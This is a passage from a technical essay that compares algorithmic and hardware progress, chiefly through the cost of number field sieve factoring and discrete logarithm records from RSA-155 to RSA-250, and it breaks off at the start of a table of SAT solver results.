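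Linear programming gives Hanson's view only partial support. Bixby reported that programmers had had essentially no success in making the simplex methods parallel, and that the standard algorithms had hardly improved since 2004, about when single-processor speeds stalled. But the barrier method, which runs well in parallel, had hardly improved either. It was increasingly the fastest method on large models mainly because new hardware gave the existing algorithm more cores to use. Integer programming gained another factor of 16 between 2009 and 2012. Its solvers can explore separate branches in parallel, so this result could fit Hanson's view, but many of the gains in such solvers come from simplifying the problem before the search starts, which has little to do with cores.

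A fair test would choose its fields in advance, sort them into two groups by how well their work divides among processors, and time successive programs on the same machine, so as not to count better use of new hardware as a better algorithm. Hanson's theory predicts that the two groups improve at similar rates until about 2004 and diverge afterwards. To distinguish between the two versions of his theory, the test would also need the date each winning method was first published. If most were decades old when users adopted them, they had to wait until machines were big enough to run them. If most were new, faster machines may have helped researchers find them.

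## Predicting the cost of a factoring record from earlier ones

Grace could not divide progress in factoring between hardware and algorithms because she had no estimate of how long a larger number should take. Cryptographers have a formula for estimating this. Factoring also suits an extrapolated baseline better than most problems because anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors, record-setting teams usually publish their computing times, and the test problems stay the same. Most of these problems come from a list of challenge numbers that dates from 1991, each the product of two large secret primes, so a team working through the list can't choose a number that its software handles unusually well. According to *Integer Factorisation, Fermat & Machine Learning on a Classical Computer* (2023), the list was meant to encourage research and track how hard factoring is in practice.

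The numbers have the same form as the public keys of RSA, an encryption system that fails if somebody factors the key. Some are named for their length in decimal digits, such as RSA-155 and RSA-240, and others for their length in bits, such as RSA-768, which has 232 decimal digits.

According to Brent (2000), *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms*, the running time of the number field sieve (NFS) depends mainly on the size of the number and hardly at all on the size of its factors. One 768-bit key is therefore about as hard to factor as another, and it makes sense to ask how much harder a 1,024-bit key is. Numbers of a special form are an exception. A team factored 2¹⁰³⁹ − 1 in 2007 with about a tenth of the effort that RSA-768 took, although it is a far larger number.

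### How the number field sieve works

The sieve relies on an older method. If x² and y² leave the same remainder on division by N, then N divides (x − y)(x + y), and for a random such pair the greatest common divisor of x − y and N is a proper factor of N at least half the time. For N = 1,649, the square of 41 leaves the remainder 32 = 2⁵, and the square of 43 leaves 200 = 2³ × 5². Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves the remainder 114, 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. The difference between 114 and 80 is 34, and the greatest common divisor of 34 and 1,649 is 17, which gives the factorization 1,649 = 17 × 97.

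This works because 32 and 200 have only small prime factors, so a few of them soon combine into a square. Mathematicians call such numbers *smooth*. Large numbers are rarely smooth, and NFS owes its speed to a construction that needs smoothness only from much smaller numbers than older methods did. It has four main stages:

- **Polynomial selection.** The program looks for two polynomials whose values at some shared whole number m are both multiples of N. Every pair of whole numbers (a, b) then yields two integers, one from each polynomial, and good polynomials make both likely to be smooth.
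- **Sieving.** The program searches for pairs (a, b) that yield two smooth integers. Each such pair is a *relation*. Instead of dividing every candidate by every prime, the program takes one prime at a time and marks the candidates it divides, then keeps those with many marks.
- **Linear algebra.** After discarding useless relations and merging others, the program builds a matrix recording which primes occur an odd number of times in each row. It then looks for sets of rows that together contain every prime an even number of times, as 32 and 200 did in the example. The matrix is sparse, which means that nearly all its entries are zero.
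- **Square root.** The program computes x and y from one of these sets and takes the greatest common divisor.

Kleinjung, Aoki and colleagues (2010), in *Factorization of a 768-bit RSA modulus*, give enough detail to compare the stages for RSA-768, which they factored in December 2009:

| Stage | Approximate computing time |
|---|---|
| Polynomial selection | 40 core-years |
| Sieving | 1,500 core-years |
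| Linear algebra | 155 core-years |
| Square root | Less than half a day |

Sieving takes the most computation, but it is the easiest stage to run because separate machines can search separate regions without communicating. The linear algebra for RSA-768 involved a matrix with 193 million rows, and the processors working on it had to keep exchanging data. Thomé (2024), in *Large-scale computational records for public-key cryptography*, notes that linear algebra takes somewhat less computation than sieving but needs expensive hardware, so core-years understate its monetary cost.

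The team did about twice as much sieving as it strictly needed, because the extra relations produced an easier matrix, and a slight disturbance can ruin the matrix step, whereas sieving needs little care once it is running. This was sensible, but it made the published time longer than the minimum that the methods of 2009 required. The total is also a little imprecise, since the record paper puts it at almost 2,000 core-years, while *A Heterogeneous computing environment to solve the 768-bit RSA challenge* (Kleinjung, Bos and colleagues, 2010) gives more than 1,700.

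### The running-time formula

The expected running time of NFS for a large number N is

$$T(N)=\exp\left((c+o(1))\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right),\qquad c=\left(\tfrac{64}{9}\right)^{1/3}\approx 1.923$$

where ln is the natural logarithm. Nobody has proved the formula. It assumes that the integers in the sieving stage are smooth as often as random integers of the same size, which is not quite true.

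The o(1) term is an unknown quantity that shrinks to zero as N grows. Because it is in the exponent, even a small value matters at practical sizes. For a 1,024-bit number, the two logarithmic terms multiply to about 31.3, so an o(1) of 0.1 would multiply the predicted work by e^3.13, or about 23. With o(1) set to zero, the formula predicts about 10²³ operations for RSA-768. Kleinjung and colleagues put the actual work at around 2⁶⁷ instructions, or 1.5 × 10²⁰, which is roughly 700 times less.

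For this reason, people use the formula only for the ratio between two sizes, which is the R of an extrapolated baseline. Error common to both sizes then mostly cancels. An o(1) of 0.1 at both sizes changes the ratio between 768 and 1,024 bits by a factor of 1.45, and that between 140 and 155 digits by only 1.11. In *Factoring estimates for a 1024-bit RSA modulus*, Lenstra, Tromer and colleagues consider it reasonable to ignore the term when the logarithms of the two numbers are close, but warn that doing so may mislead when they are far apart.

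The cancellation works only if o(1) hardly changes between the two sizes, and theory gives little help in checking that. Cavallar, Dodson and colleagues (2000), in *Factorization of a 512–Bit RSA Modulus*, neglected the term, stating that it was proportional to 1/ln N. Le Gluher, Spaenlehauer and Thomé (2020), in *Refined Analysis of the Asymptotic Complexity of the Number Field Sieve*, proved, under the usual assumptions, that it shrinks far more slowly. As a fraction of the main exponent, it behaves like

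$$\frac{4\ln\ln\ln N}{3\ln\ln N}$$

with an endless series of smaller corrections after it. One might hope to improve the formula by including some of them. For a 1,024-bit number, the formula gives 2⁸⁷ operations with no correction, 2¹²⁰ with the first and 2⁷⁸ with the first two. The authors computed more than a hundred corrections and found that the series begins to settle down only for numbers of about 100 billion bits. At any size that people use, the plain formula is the first term of a series that doesn't converge.

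They add that the standard way of choosing RSA key sizes is to set o(1) to zero and scale up from a record. To show how wrong the resulting estimate can be, they built an artificial function that belongs to the same family as the formula. The function grows by a factor of 2⁹ between 512 and 2,048 bits, but dropping its o(1) term gives a factor of 2²⁸. Real factoring need not behave like this, but the possibility can't be ruled out from the formula alone. Thomé trusts estimates only up to 1,024 bits, where existing software can supply them.

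Long extrapolations have also failed because settings were scaled up from a much smaller problem. In 2002 the designers of TWIRL, a proposed factoring machine, chose its settings for 1,024 bits by scaling up those of a 512-bit factorisation. Lenstra and colleagues tested numbers of the kind the machine would sieve, and their results suggested that the settings were over-optimistic. Such scaling is risky partly because a program runs almost as well when its bound on the size of small primes is slightly too low, but slows down sharply when the bound is much too low. A bound that is slightly too low at 512 bits, where it does no harm, can become much too low after scaling. The designers then adopted more realistic settings, and a more efficient design roughly offset the extra cost.

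### A prediction over fifteen digits

The formula does much better over short distances. In August 1999 Cavallar and colleagues factored RSA-155, six months after RSA-140. They measured the work in *MIPS-years*, where one MIPS-year is what a machine running a million instructions per second does in a year. RSA-140 had taken about 2,000 MIPS-years, and the formula makes RSA-155 about 7 times harder, for a baseline of 14,000. The actual cost was 8,400, so the algorithmic factor is about 1.7. (Brent puts the ratio at 6.5, which would lower the factor to about 1.5.)

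RSA-130, factored in 1996, allows a comparison over a longer period. It took about 1,000 MIPS-years, and RSA-155 should have been about 28 times harder. This gives a baseline of 28,000 MIPS-years and an algorithmic factor of 3.3. *Comparing Cryptographic Key Sizes*, sent to a mailing list in 1997, two years before the record, gives the same baseline figure for a 512-bit key.

This case is stronger than most residuals because the team had separately measured the likely cause. A new method of polynomial selection had produced polynomials for RSA-155 that yielded 13.5 times as many relations as an average pair. For RSA-140 the advantage had been about 8, so the polynomials had improved by a factor of 1.7, the same as the unexplained saving. They were 4.2 times better than those for RSA-130, somewhat more than the 3.3 to be explained, but the earlier costs are round numbers and the formula is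 approximate.

Part of the factor of 1.7 came from a longer search rather than a better method, as the team spent 100 MIPS-years on polynomials instead of 60. It estimated that doubling the search would have taken another 100 MIPS-years and saved 110 in sieving, a net saving of only 10.

### What a MIPS-year leaves out

Measuring cost in MIPS-years does not fully remove the need for a hardware factor. A faster machine completes more MIPS-years in a year, but an instruction on one processor may do more than an instruction on another, and a processor completes no instructions while it waits for memory. Brent called the MIPS-year a convenient measure that "should not be taken too seriously".

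For RSA-155, Cavallar and colleagues estimated the number of instructions by multiplying each contributor's processor time by an estimated average speed. The largest contributor supplied 3,057 processor-days at an estimated 285 million instructions per second, or 2,387 MIPS-years. If the unit were reliable, each MIPS-year should have produced about the same number of relations for every contributor, but among those using the program's main sieving method, the number ranged from 11,500 to 24,000. Some of that spread has other causes, because the yield falls as the search goes on and PCs often recorded elapsed time instead of processor time. Still, this twofold variation within one project makes MIPS-years a weak basis for comparing projects ten years apart.

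Memory is the hardest part to convert. The 1997 message reports the cryptographer Arjen Lenstra's estimate that 500,000 MIPS-years would be enough for a 600-bit key, but only if the workstations had enough memory. For RSA-768, cores with at least 2 GB of memory sieved with one set of bounds, and cores with less used smaller bounds. The team did not use machines with less than 1 GB. Newer machines thus ran the same program both faster and with better settings, and no single conversion rate can capture this interaction between hardware and algorithm.

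Thomé says in his course slides, *CSE291-14* (2022), that researchers had "all but abandoned" such universal units for about twenty years. They now name one type of processor and state how much computing time the whole computation would have taken on it.

### From 768 to 1,024 bits

The most consequential use of the formula has been to estimate the cost of breaking 1,024-bit keys, which were in wide use when RSA-768 fell. With o(1) set to zero, the calculation runs as follows:

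| Size of N | ln N | (ln N)^(1/3) | (ln ln N)^(2/3) | Exponent, with c = 1.923 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 bits | 532.3 | 8.105 | 3.403 | 53.03 |
| 1,024 bits | 709.8 | 8.920 | 3.506 | 60.14 |

The exponents differ by 7.11, which gives a ratio of e^7.11, or about 1,200. Kleinjung and colleagues gave the same estimate as a round number, writing that a 1,024-bit number would be "about a thousand times harder". Multiplying 1,500 core-years by 1,200 gives a baseline of 1.8 million core-years for the sieving on their standard processor, a 2.2 GHz Opteron.

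The formula overstated the work for RSA-768 by a factor of about 700. If it overstates the work by the same factor at every size, the error cancels and the ratio stays at 1,200. But the record fits equally well if the effective constant in the exponent is 1.68 instead of 1.923, and then the ratio is only about 500. One record isn't enough to tell which case is right, so the baseline is uncertain by a factor of two or more, even before accounting for hardware.

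An extrapolation over a shorter range had seemed to work almost perfectly. In November 2005 *RSA-640 factored*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, took the 80 machines and five months that RSA-640 had needed and multiplied by 60, the formula's ratio of the work for 768 bits to the work for 640. That gave 4,800 machines for five months, or 2,000 machine-years, and the record four years later took almost 2,000 core-years. The agreement is partly luck, because the prediction made no allowance for better algorithms and the RSA-768 team did twice the sieving it needed, so two errors in opposite directions may have cancelled. The message itself called it unlikely that the running time would follow the formula exactly.

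Kleinjung and colleagues also forecast when an open academic effort like theirs might factor a 1,024-bit number. They were confident it would not happen within five years, but thought that, optimistically, it might within ten. They based this on the previous decade's progress. Academics first factored a 512-bit key in 1999, and ten years later they factored one several thousand times harder.

That precedent depended heavily on using more processor time. Sieving took 35.7 processor-years for RSA-155 and 1,500 for RSA-768, or 42 times as much. The team estimated that the average processor in 1999 ran at about 234 million instructions per second. If the Opteron completed one instruction per clock tick, it was 9.4 times faster. By the formula, RSA-768 is about 6,000 times harder than RSA-155, which leaves a factor of about 15 for algorithms, code and settings. On a logarithmic scale, extra processor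 time accounts for 43% of the gain, algorithms, code and settings together for 31%, and faster processors for 26%.

These shares are rough, since they rest on a long extrapolation and a guess about the Opteron. With only the necessary sieving, the factor of 15 would have been closer to 30. Even so, at a constant budget, factoring had become perhaps 140 to 280 times cheaper over the decade. The forecast was for another effort "on the same limited scale", which required factoring to become a thousand times cheaper, and so required faster progress than in the decade on which the forecast was based.

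### Predicting the date instead of the cost

A cost baseline leaves open when anybody will spend the money. Brent tried to predict the date directly, by fitting a straight line to the records from 1964 to April 2000. With D for the number of decimal digits and Y for the year, his line is

$$D^{1/3}=\frac{Y-1928.6}{13.24}\qquad\text{or}\qquad Y=13.24\,D^{1/3}+1928.6$$

The cube root comes from the running-time formula, in which the logarithm of the computation required grows roughly like the cube root of the number of digits, if one treats the slowly changing ln ln N term as constant. If computing power doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises linearly with time, so the cube root of the number of digits that people can factor should too. Brent offered the extrapolation to 1,024 bits "for what it is worth".

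| Number | Digits | Date from Brent's line | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-200 | 200 | January 2006 | May 2005 |
| RSA-768 | 232 | December 2009 | December 2009 |
| RSA-240 | 240 | Late 2010 | November 2019 |
| RSA-250 | 250 | January 2012 | February 2020 |
| A 1,024-bit number | 309 | Early 2018 | Not by March 2024 |

The line predicted records well for almost ten years. *Architecture of a Quantum Multicomputer Optimized for Shor's Factoring Algorithm*, a thesis written a few years before RSA-768 was factored, judged progress to be on track. The formula's date for RSA-768 is correct to the month, but that accuracy is partly luck, because rounding the constant 1928.6 to one decimal place can by itself shift the date by more than two weeks. The next record came nine years later than the formula predicted.

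The theoretical case for the line was weaker than the fit suggested. Most of the records Brent used came from older methods, whose running-time formula has a square root in place of the cube root. In the list in Cavallar and colleagues, the NFS records begin only in 1996. The switch to NFS gave a large one-time gain. RSA-129 took 5,000 MIPS-years with the quadratic sieve in 1994, while the slightly larger RSA-130 took 1,000 with NFS two years later. Extrapolating a straight line through such records assumes that similar changes of algorithm will recur at regular intervals.

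Brent expected factoring records to grow by three or four digits a year if computing power doubled every 18 months and nothing else changed. The line extrapolated from earlier records predicted six or seven. Nearly half of the predicted progress therefore had to come from better algorithms or larger budgets. Brent thought the recent algorithmic gains "seem unlikely to be repeated", though he also said that algorithmic improvements are very hard to anticipate.

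The RSA challenge set no limit on the amount or type of computing power, and Thomé warns beside his chart of records that they do not all represent the same amount of it. A trend based on dates also depends on people wanting to set the next record. The challenge was obsolete by 2010, and Thomé describes a record as a formidable amount of work for one or two papers. By his figures, RSA-240 took about 1,000 core-years in 2019, fewer than RSA-768 had taken ten years earlier on slower cores, so the amount of computing required can't explain the long wait for RSA-240.

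## The 240-digit factoring and discrete logarithm records

Boudot and colleagues set two records in 2019. They factored RSA-240, a 795-bit number, in fewer core-years than the smaller RSA-768 had taken ten years earlier, and they computed a discrete logarithm of the same size with the same program and type of processor. They then timed part of that program on the kind of processor that another group had used for an earlier record. The extrapolated baseline therefore needs no hardware conversion, and its accuracy depends only on the scaling rule and the earlier record itself.

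### Two problems on one type of processor

For the discrete logarithm, the team chose the prime p = RSA-240 + 49,204, which shares its first 235 digits with RSA-240. It is a *safe prime*, meaning that (p − 1)/2 is also prime, which makes the linear algebra as hard as it can be for a prime of this size. The team calls this problem DLP-240.

NFS solves the two problems in almost the same way, but with different arithmetic. In a discrete logarithm computation, each relation gives a linear equation between unknown logarithms, and the linear algebra stage solves these equations. For factoring, it only matters whether a prime occurs an odd or an even number of times, so the program works with single bits, whereas for DLP-240 it has to calculate with 794-bit numbers.

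Both computations used CADO-NFS, an open-source program in development since 2007. The table below gives computing times in core-years of a 2.1 GHz Xeon Gold 6130. The last column is for RSA-250, an 829-bit number that the team factored in February 2020.

| Stage | RSA-240 | DLP-240 | RSA-250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial selection | 76 | 152 | Not included |
| Relation collection | 794 | 2,400 | 2,450 |
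| Linear algebra | 83 | 625 | 250 |
| Total | 953 | 3,177 | 2,700 |

The sieving stage is also called relation collection, a term that includes other ways of finding relations. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, quotes the RSA-250 announcement, which also gives 2,700 core-years as the total for sieving and matrix work alone.

Even these figures needed some conversion. The team ran the linear algebra for DLP-240 on a different Xeon model of the same generation, where it took about 780 core-years, and scaled that down by about a fifth, to 625, for the comparison.

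DLP-240 took 3.3 times as much computation as RSA-240. Many cryptographers had expected a much larger ratio, partly because of the previous records. RSA-768 was factored in 2009, but a 768-bit discrete logarithm was not computed until 2016 and took 3.5 times as many core-years, on faster cores. Boudot and colleagues point out that this ratio would have been significantly larger on identical hardware. They used the same program and type of processor for both 240-digit computations, so they could measure the ratio without adjusting for hardware differences.

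Relation collection took 3 times as much computing time for the discrete logarithm as for factoring, and linear algebra took 7.5 times as much. If the team had used a matrix like the one for RSA-240, the 794-bit arithmetic would have increased the linear algebra from 83 core-years to something like 66,000. Instead it accepted only relations with few large primes. Such relations are rarer and take longer to find, but they gave a matrix of 36 million rows instead of 282 million. Since the work grows roughly with the square of the number of rows, a matrix 8 times smaller reduces it by a factor of about 60. Thomé adds that the discrete logarithm version of NFS can use much better polynomials, which offsets part of the extra work.

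The ratio of 3.3 applies to safe primes. Some systems, including the signature standard DSA, use logarithms in a small subgroup, which makes the linear algebra easier, and for these the team expects a ratio close to 2 or even lower. Nearly all of the 3,177 core-years went into work that an attacker has to do only once per prime. Finding one particular logarithm then took a few thousand core-hours, and the team hadn't tried to make this step efficient.

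### A baseline without a hardware conversion

The earlier record for the comparison is the 768-bit discrete logarithm of 2016. Kleinjung, Diem and colleagues, in *Computation of a 768-bit prime field discrete logarithm*, put its cost at about 5,300 core-years on a 2.2 GHz Xeon E5-2660, of which relation collection took about 4,000. The baseline for relation collection in DLP-240 then follows in four steps:

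- **Earlier cost.** C is 4,000 core-years.
- **Difficulty.** In the NFS formula, the exponent rises from 53.03 at 768 bits to 53.85 at 795 bits. The difference is about 0.81, so R is e^0.81, or 2.25.
- **Hardware.** Boudot and colleagues had access to exactly the same processors, so H is 1 and the baseline is 4,000 × 2.25 = 9,000 core-years.
- **Observed cost.** On those processors, their program would have needed about 3,100 core-years, which gives an algorithmic factor of 2.9.

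LORIA, the team's laboratory in Nancy, announced the two records in *795-bit factoring and discrete logarithms*, which makes the same argument in rounded numbers. The new computation would have taken 25% less time than the old one although it was 2.25 times harder, which is a threefold speedup (2.25 / 0.75).

The figure of 3,100 is a projection, because nobody repeated the whole job on the old processors. Projection is fairly safe for this stage because relation collection consists of a huge number of independent searches, so researchers can time a sample and scale up. Kleinjung and colleagues describe the same practice and say that a few experiments give an accurate indication of the total.

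Relation collection took 2,400 core-years on the newer processor and would take 3,100 on the older one, so a new core was about 1.3 times as fast. Multiplying this hardware factor by the algorithmic factor of 2.9 gives a total speedup of 3.75 for this stage over the formula's prediction from the 2016 record. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms, code and settings account for 81% of the speedup and faster cores for 19%.

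In a March 2024 talk, Thomé concluded that "progress is not about Moore's law", the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The numbers support this for the speed of a single core. But chip makers have used many of the extra transistors to add cores, and measuring a computation in core-years leaves out that gain. A laboratory that pays by the chip or by the kilowatt-hour could have gained more than a factor of 1.3 from new hardware.

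The scaling rule introduces little error here because the two sizes are so close. As noted earlier, the total computing time for RSA-768 was compatible with an effective constant of 1.68 in the exponent instead of 1.923. Using 1.68 lowers the ratio between 768 and 795 bits only from 2.25 to 2.03, and the algorithmic factor from 2.9 to 2.6. Le Gluher and colleagues warn against dropping the unknown term in the formula, but their worst examples involve jumps of a thousand bits or more, and this one is 27 bits. Thomé says that computing time can also change dramatically when a larger problem calls for a polynomial of higher degree, but this comparison avoids that because both discrete logarithm records used polynomials of degree 3 and 4.

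### The earlier record could have been cheaper

The weak input is C. The team that set the 768-bit record went on collecting relations long after it had enough, because extra relations allow a smaller matrix. Afterwards it worked out what would have happened if it had stopped sooner. These are three of its cases, in core-years:

| Relation collection | Linear algebra (estimated) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
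| 1,300 | 6,575 | 7,875 |
| 2,100 | 1,120 | 3,220 |
| 4,000 (as done) | 760 | 4,760 |

The last 1,900 core-years of relation collection reduced the linear algebra by only 360 core-years. The team still considered the extra collection worthwhile because a smaller matrix saved calendar time and trouble, as it had for RSA-768. The team's total in core-years was therefore higher than the methods of 2016 required.

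Measuring this effect requires comparing both stages together, since one was traded for the other. If DLP-240's linear algebra would also have run 1.3 times slower on the old cores, the computation's two main stages would have taken about 3,900 core-years there. Extrapolating from the record as it was done gives a baseline of 4,760 × 2.25, or about 10,700 core-years, and an algorithmic factor of 2.7. Extrapolating from the plan in the table with the fewest core-years gives a baseline of about 7,200 core-years and a factor of 1.9.

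The lower figure probably understates the gain, because the DLP-240 team also preferred to spend core-years on the easier stage and collected more relations than it strictly needed. After the first round of removing useless relations, it had 30% more relations than unknowns, which it called an enormous excess. A gain between 2 and 3 seems fair, which puts the headline figure of 3 at the top of the range.

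The 2016 record, at 768 bits, had also taken much less computing time than an extrapolation predicted. The previous discrete logarithm record, at 596 bits, had taken 130 core-years. The formula makes 768 bits about 275 times harder, which gives a baseline of roughly 36,000 core-years, nearly 7 times the actual computing time. Kleinjung and colleagues called the extrapolation meaningless in retrospect. The software had improved, and one of the techniques that saved the most time at 768 bits would not have worked at the smaller size.

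### From RSA-768 to RSA-240

Boudot and colleagues declined to make the same calculation for factoring, because it would not separate better methods from faster cores. Sieving for RSA-768 took about 1,500 core-years on a 2.2 GHz Opteron. Multiplying by 2.25 gives a prediction of 3,375 core-years for RSA-240 on the same Opteron. Relation collection for RSA-240 took 794 core-years on a Xeon Gold 6130, so the prediction was 4.3 times too high, but that ratio includes the effects of both the methods and the hardware.

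Clock speed doesn't help to separate hardware gains from algorithmic ones. The Xeon runs at 2.1 GHz, slightly slower than the Opteron, though it surely does more in each cycle. Linear algebra provides some indirect evidence. The matrix stage of RSA-768 took 155 core-years in 2009, and "Computation of a 768-bit prime field discrete logarithm" estimates that it would take about 75 on the newer equipment used for that record. This suggests that the newer cores were about twice as fast, and the Xeon Gold is faster again by a factor of 1.3. But linear algebra is a different stage with different demands on memory, and some of the saving may have come from better code.

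So the hardware factor for sieving could be anywhere from, say, 1.5 to 3. The earlier cost is uncertain too, since Kleinjung and colleagues did about twice as much sieving for RSA-768 as they strictly needed. The algorithmic factor depends on both:

| Assumed speed of a new core relative to an old one | Algorithmic factor from the actual sieving | Algorithmic factor from half the sieving |
|---|---|---|
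| 1 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The result runs from 0.7 to 2.8 over the plausible range of hardware factors. The low end would mean that the methods of 2019 were worse than those of 2009, which nobody believes but the calculation can't rule out. Halving the old sieving is an extreme correction, because less sieving would have left a harder matrix, but even without it the estimate varies by a factor of two on the hardware conversion alone. The discrete logarithm comparison avoids this problem because it used identical processors.

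Published totals for RSA-768 also vary. Its own team's papers give 1,700 and almost 2,000 core-years, but other sources give less. Thomé's 2024 talk has 1,500, which matches the sieving alone, and lecture slides from Thomé's 2022 course, *The Number Field Sieve*, have 1,000. The same slides list one core-year for the 1999 factorisation of a 512-bit key, although its sieving took 35.7 processor-years at the time, so the figures for at least some older records are evidently converted to newer cores. Dividing a value of C from such a table by a hardware factor risks correcting for hardware twice.

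### Where the savings came from

The largest change in DLP-240 was in how the program divided up its search. NFS programs search the pairs (a, b) in batches. For each batch they pick a number q, called the *special-q*, and search some area of the pairs for which q divides one of the two integers that have to be smooth. Dividing that integer by q leaves a smaller number, which is more likely to be smooth.

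In a discrete logarithm computation, a large special-q adds one more large prime to every relation, which tends to enlarge the matrix. The 2016 team therefore used only fairly small primes as special-qs. This left just 22 million of them, and the team had to search between 2³⁸ and 2⁴⁰ pairs for each. Searching a larger area brings diminishing returns, since the pairs farther out give larger integers, which are less often smooth.

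Boudot and colleagues instead made each special-q the product of two primes, both below 100 million. Primes this small do not enlarge the matrix, and they have enough products to give the team 3.67 billion special-qs, so the program could stop after searching 2³¹ pairs for each. It searched about 8 × 10¹⁸ pairs, roughly half as many as the 2016 record team had searched for an easier problem. Part of that difference is because the 2016 team collected more relations than it needed. Kleinjung had proposed composite special-qs in 2006 for estimating how much computation it would take to factor a 1,024-bit number, but as far as Boudot's team knew, no one had used them in any real computation.

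RSA-240 gained more from *batch smoothness detection*, a way of testing many integers together without sieving. The program multiplies all the small primes into one enormous number P and all the candidates into another, M. It computes the remainder of P divided by M, then the remainders when that result is divided by the product of each half of the candidates, and so on down to the individual candidates. The program uses each candidate's final remainder to find which small primes divide it. Fast multiplication of huge integers keeps the time per candidate low, provided there are not too many candidates.

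The program first sieves one integer in each pair for smoothness, then applies the batch test to the other only if the pair survives. This helps only when few pairs survive. In DLP-240, about 7,000 of 2 billion pairs survived for each special-q, so the batch test took little time, and skipping the second sieve cut time and memory by about half. In factoring, the usual settings leave far too many survivors. Allowing fewer large primes reduces their number but also yields fewer relations per special-q. After many simulations, the team sieved both integers for special-qs up to 2.1 billion, which took 280 core-years, and used the batch test for larger ones, which took 514 core-years.

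The 2016 discrete logarithm record already used batch testing, so batch testing does not explain the threefold gain in the discrete logarithm. Its benefit also depends on the size of the problem. When the 2016 team tried it on a 640-bit problem, it helped only a little, but at 768 bits it nearly halved the computing time for relation collection. A researcher who compared old and new programs only on a small problem would have missed most of the improvement.

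Choosing these settings is difficult because they affect the matrix as well as the search, and the size of the matrix is normally unknown until most of the relations have been collected. Kleinjung and colleagues, planning the 2016 record, described their estimate as an educated guess. The 2019 team built a simulator that runs the real search for a small sample of special-qs, then makes fake relations by replacing the primes in the real ones with others of similar size. The ordinary software turns the fake relations into a fake matrix, and timing a few multiplications with it gives an estimate of how long the linear algebra will take.

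When relation collection for DLP-240 began in August 2018, the simulator predicted a matrix with 37.1 million rows. The real matrix would have had 38.9 million at the same density. For RSA-240, the team simulated the problem at a hundredth of its size to save disk space, and the predicted matrix size was within 17% of the real one. That was accurate enough to reject bad settings before using hundreds of core-years on them.

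Better code contributed too. In its conference slides, the team reported significant improvements since 2016 to the part of CADO-NFS that collects relations. Boudot and colleagues mention less idle time when many cores work together and more freedom in the choice of parameters. The CADO-NFS change list (2019) includes the removal of a limit on the width of the search area. LORIA credits the speedup to algorithmic improvements and a "vastly improved" implementation, but does not say how much each contributed. Separating the two would require running the new code with the old settings and the old code with the new ones.

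### Whether tuning is progress

Under the definition used so far, all of this belongs to the algorithmic factor. One can object that hardly any of the ideas were new. Batch smoothness detection dates from around 2000 and composite special-qs from 2006, and the team calls some of its techniques folklore. A well-informed, patient group might have come close to the same result in 2016. On that view, the earlier record computation was badly tuned by later standards, and the 2019 team sped up the work with methods that had been available for years.

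Boudot (2017), in *On Improving Integer Factorization and Discrete Logarithm Computation using Partial Triangulation*, roughly separates the effect of parameters from that of methods. Boudot, later a member of the record team, estimated that the 768-bit discrete logarithm would take 2,350 core-years with the best parameters then known, and 1,260 with several improvements to the stages of NFS, so the improvements alone give a speedup of about 1.9. If his cores were comparable to those of the record, the drop from the actual 5,300 core-years to 2,350 would come mostly from better parameters. Comparing his figures with the 3,177 core-years of DLP-240 requires the same assumption.

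Whether the speedup factor should include tuning depends on how it will be used. An estimate of how long a key will stay safe should include all the gains from tuning, because an attacker can download CADO-NFS and the parameters the team published. Extrapolating a rate of progress requires more care, because tuning yields little more once a program's settings are near their optimum. It would therefore be a mistake to project a threefold improvement every few years from a record in which tuning played a large part.

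The simulator outputs only a list of settings, but it looks more like a lasting improvement in method than a lucky choice of parameters does. Good settings depend on the size of the problem, so each new record needs a new search for them, and a tool that finds them reliably keeps saving time.

### RSA-250 and the formula

All the baselines so far assume that the formula's ratio is correct, because the software also changed between records and the ratio couldn't be checked separately. RSA-240 and RSA-250 are a rare exception, because the same team factored both within a few months, using the same program and similar parameters, and reported both computing times for the same processor. If nothing else changed, the ratio of those times is a direct test of the formula.

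From 795 to 829 bits, the exponent in the formula rises from 53.85 to 54.84, so RSA-250 should be 2.7 times as hard as RSA-240. Relation collection rose from 794 to 2,450 core-years, a factor of 3.1, and linear algebra from 83 to 250, a factor of 3.0. The two stages together rose by a factor of 3.1. Dividing the published totals of 2,700 and 953 core-years gives 2.8, but only the RSA-240 total includes polynomial selection. Thomé's later figures of 2,900 and 1,000 give 2.9. The formula's estimate was within about 15% of these ratios, much closer than its derivation would suggest.

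The program may explain some of the excess. CADO-NFS couldn't sieve with primes above 2³¹, a limit the team judged close to the best value at 795 bits. For RSA-250 the team kept the same limit and doubled the area searched for each special-q. A larger number normally needs a higher bound, so the program was probably a little further from its best settings at the larger size. The linear algebra also grew more than the larger matrix accounts for. The matrix for RSA-250 had 405 million rows with 252 entries each, against 282 million with 200, which should have increased the work by a factor of 2.6, but the actual factor was 3.

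A gap of this size hardly matters over 34 bits, but it grows quickly over larger increases in key size. Between 829 and 1,024 bits, the formula gives a ratio of 200, so factoring a 1,024-bit key would take 540,000 core-years with the software of 2020. If computing time instead keeps growing as fast as it did from RSA-240 to RSA-250, the ratio is about 390, and the key would take more than a million core-years.

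The total computing time for RSA-768 was consistent with slower growth than the formula predicts, while this pair of records suggests faster growth. Two sizes are too few to determine which is right. Thomé notes that the computing time of NFS oscillates somewhat around its trend, and sees hardly any justification for fitting this particular curve to the records instead of a straight line or a parabola. Running CADO-NFS on a series of smaller numbers would provide more data points with less computation, but those runs would miss the techniques that only help at record size.

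## Running old and new solvers on old and new machines

Comparisons of factoring records rely on extrapolation, but programs for satisfiability, linear programming and chess finish in minutes or hours. Enough of the old ones still run for experimenters to test them directly, as Grace proposed in 2013. Of the three tests, only the one for satisfiability ran both old and new solvers on both old and new machines.

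### Satisfiability solvers from 1996 to 2019

Fichte and colleagues compared new solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one. The old computer was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 with 1.5 GB of memory. The new one, bought in 2019, had 3 GHz Xeon Silver processors. On both machines, each solver got 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per problem. The 200 problems were a standard selection from the 2009 and 2012 competitions.

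| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
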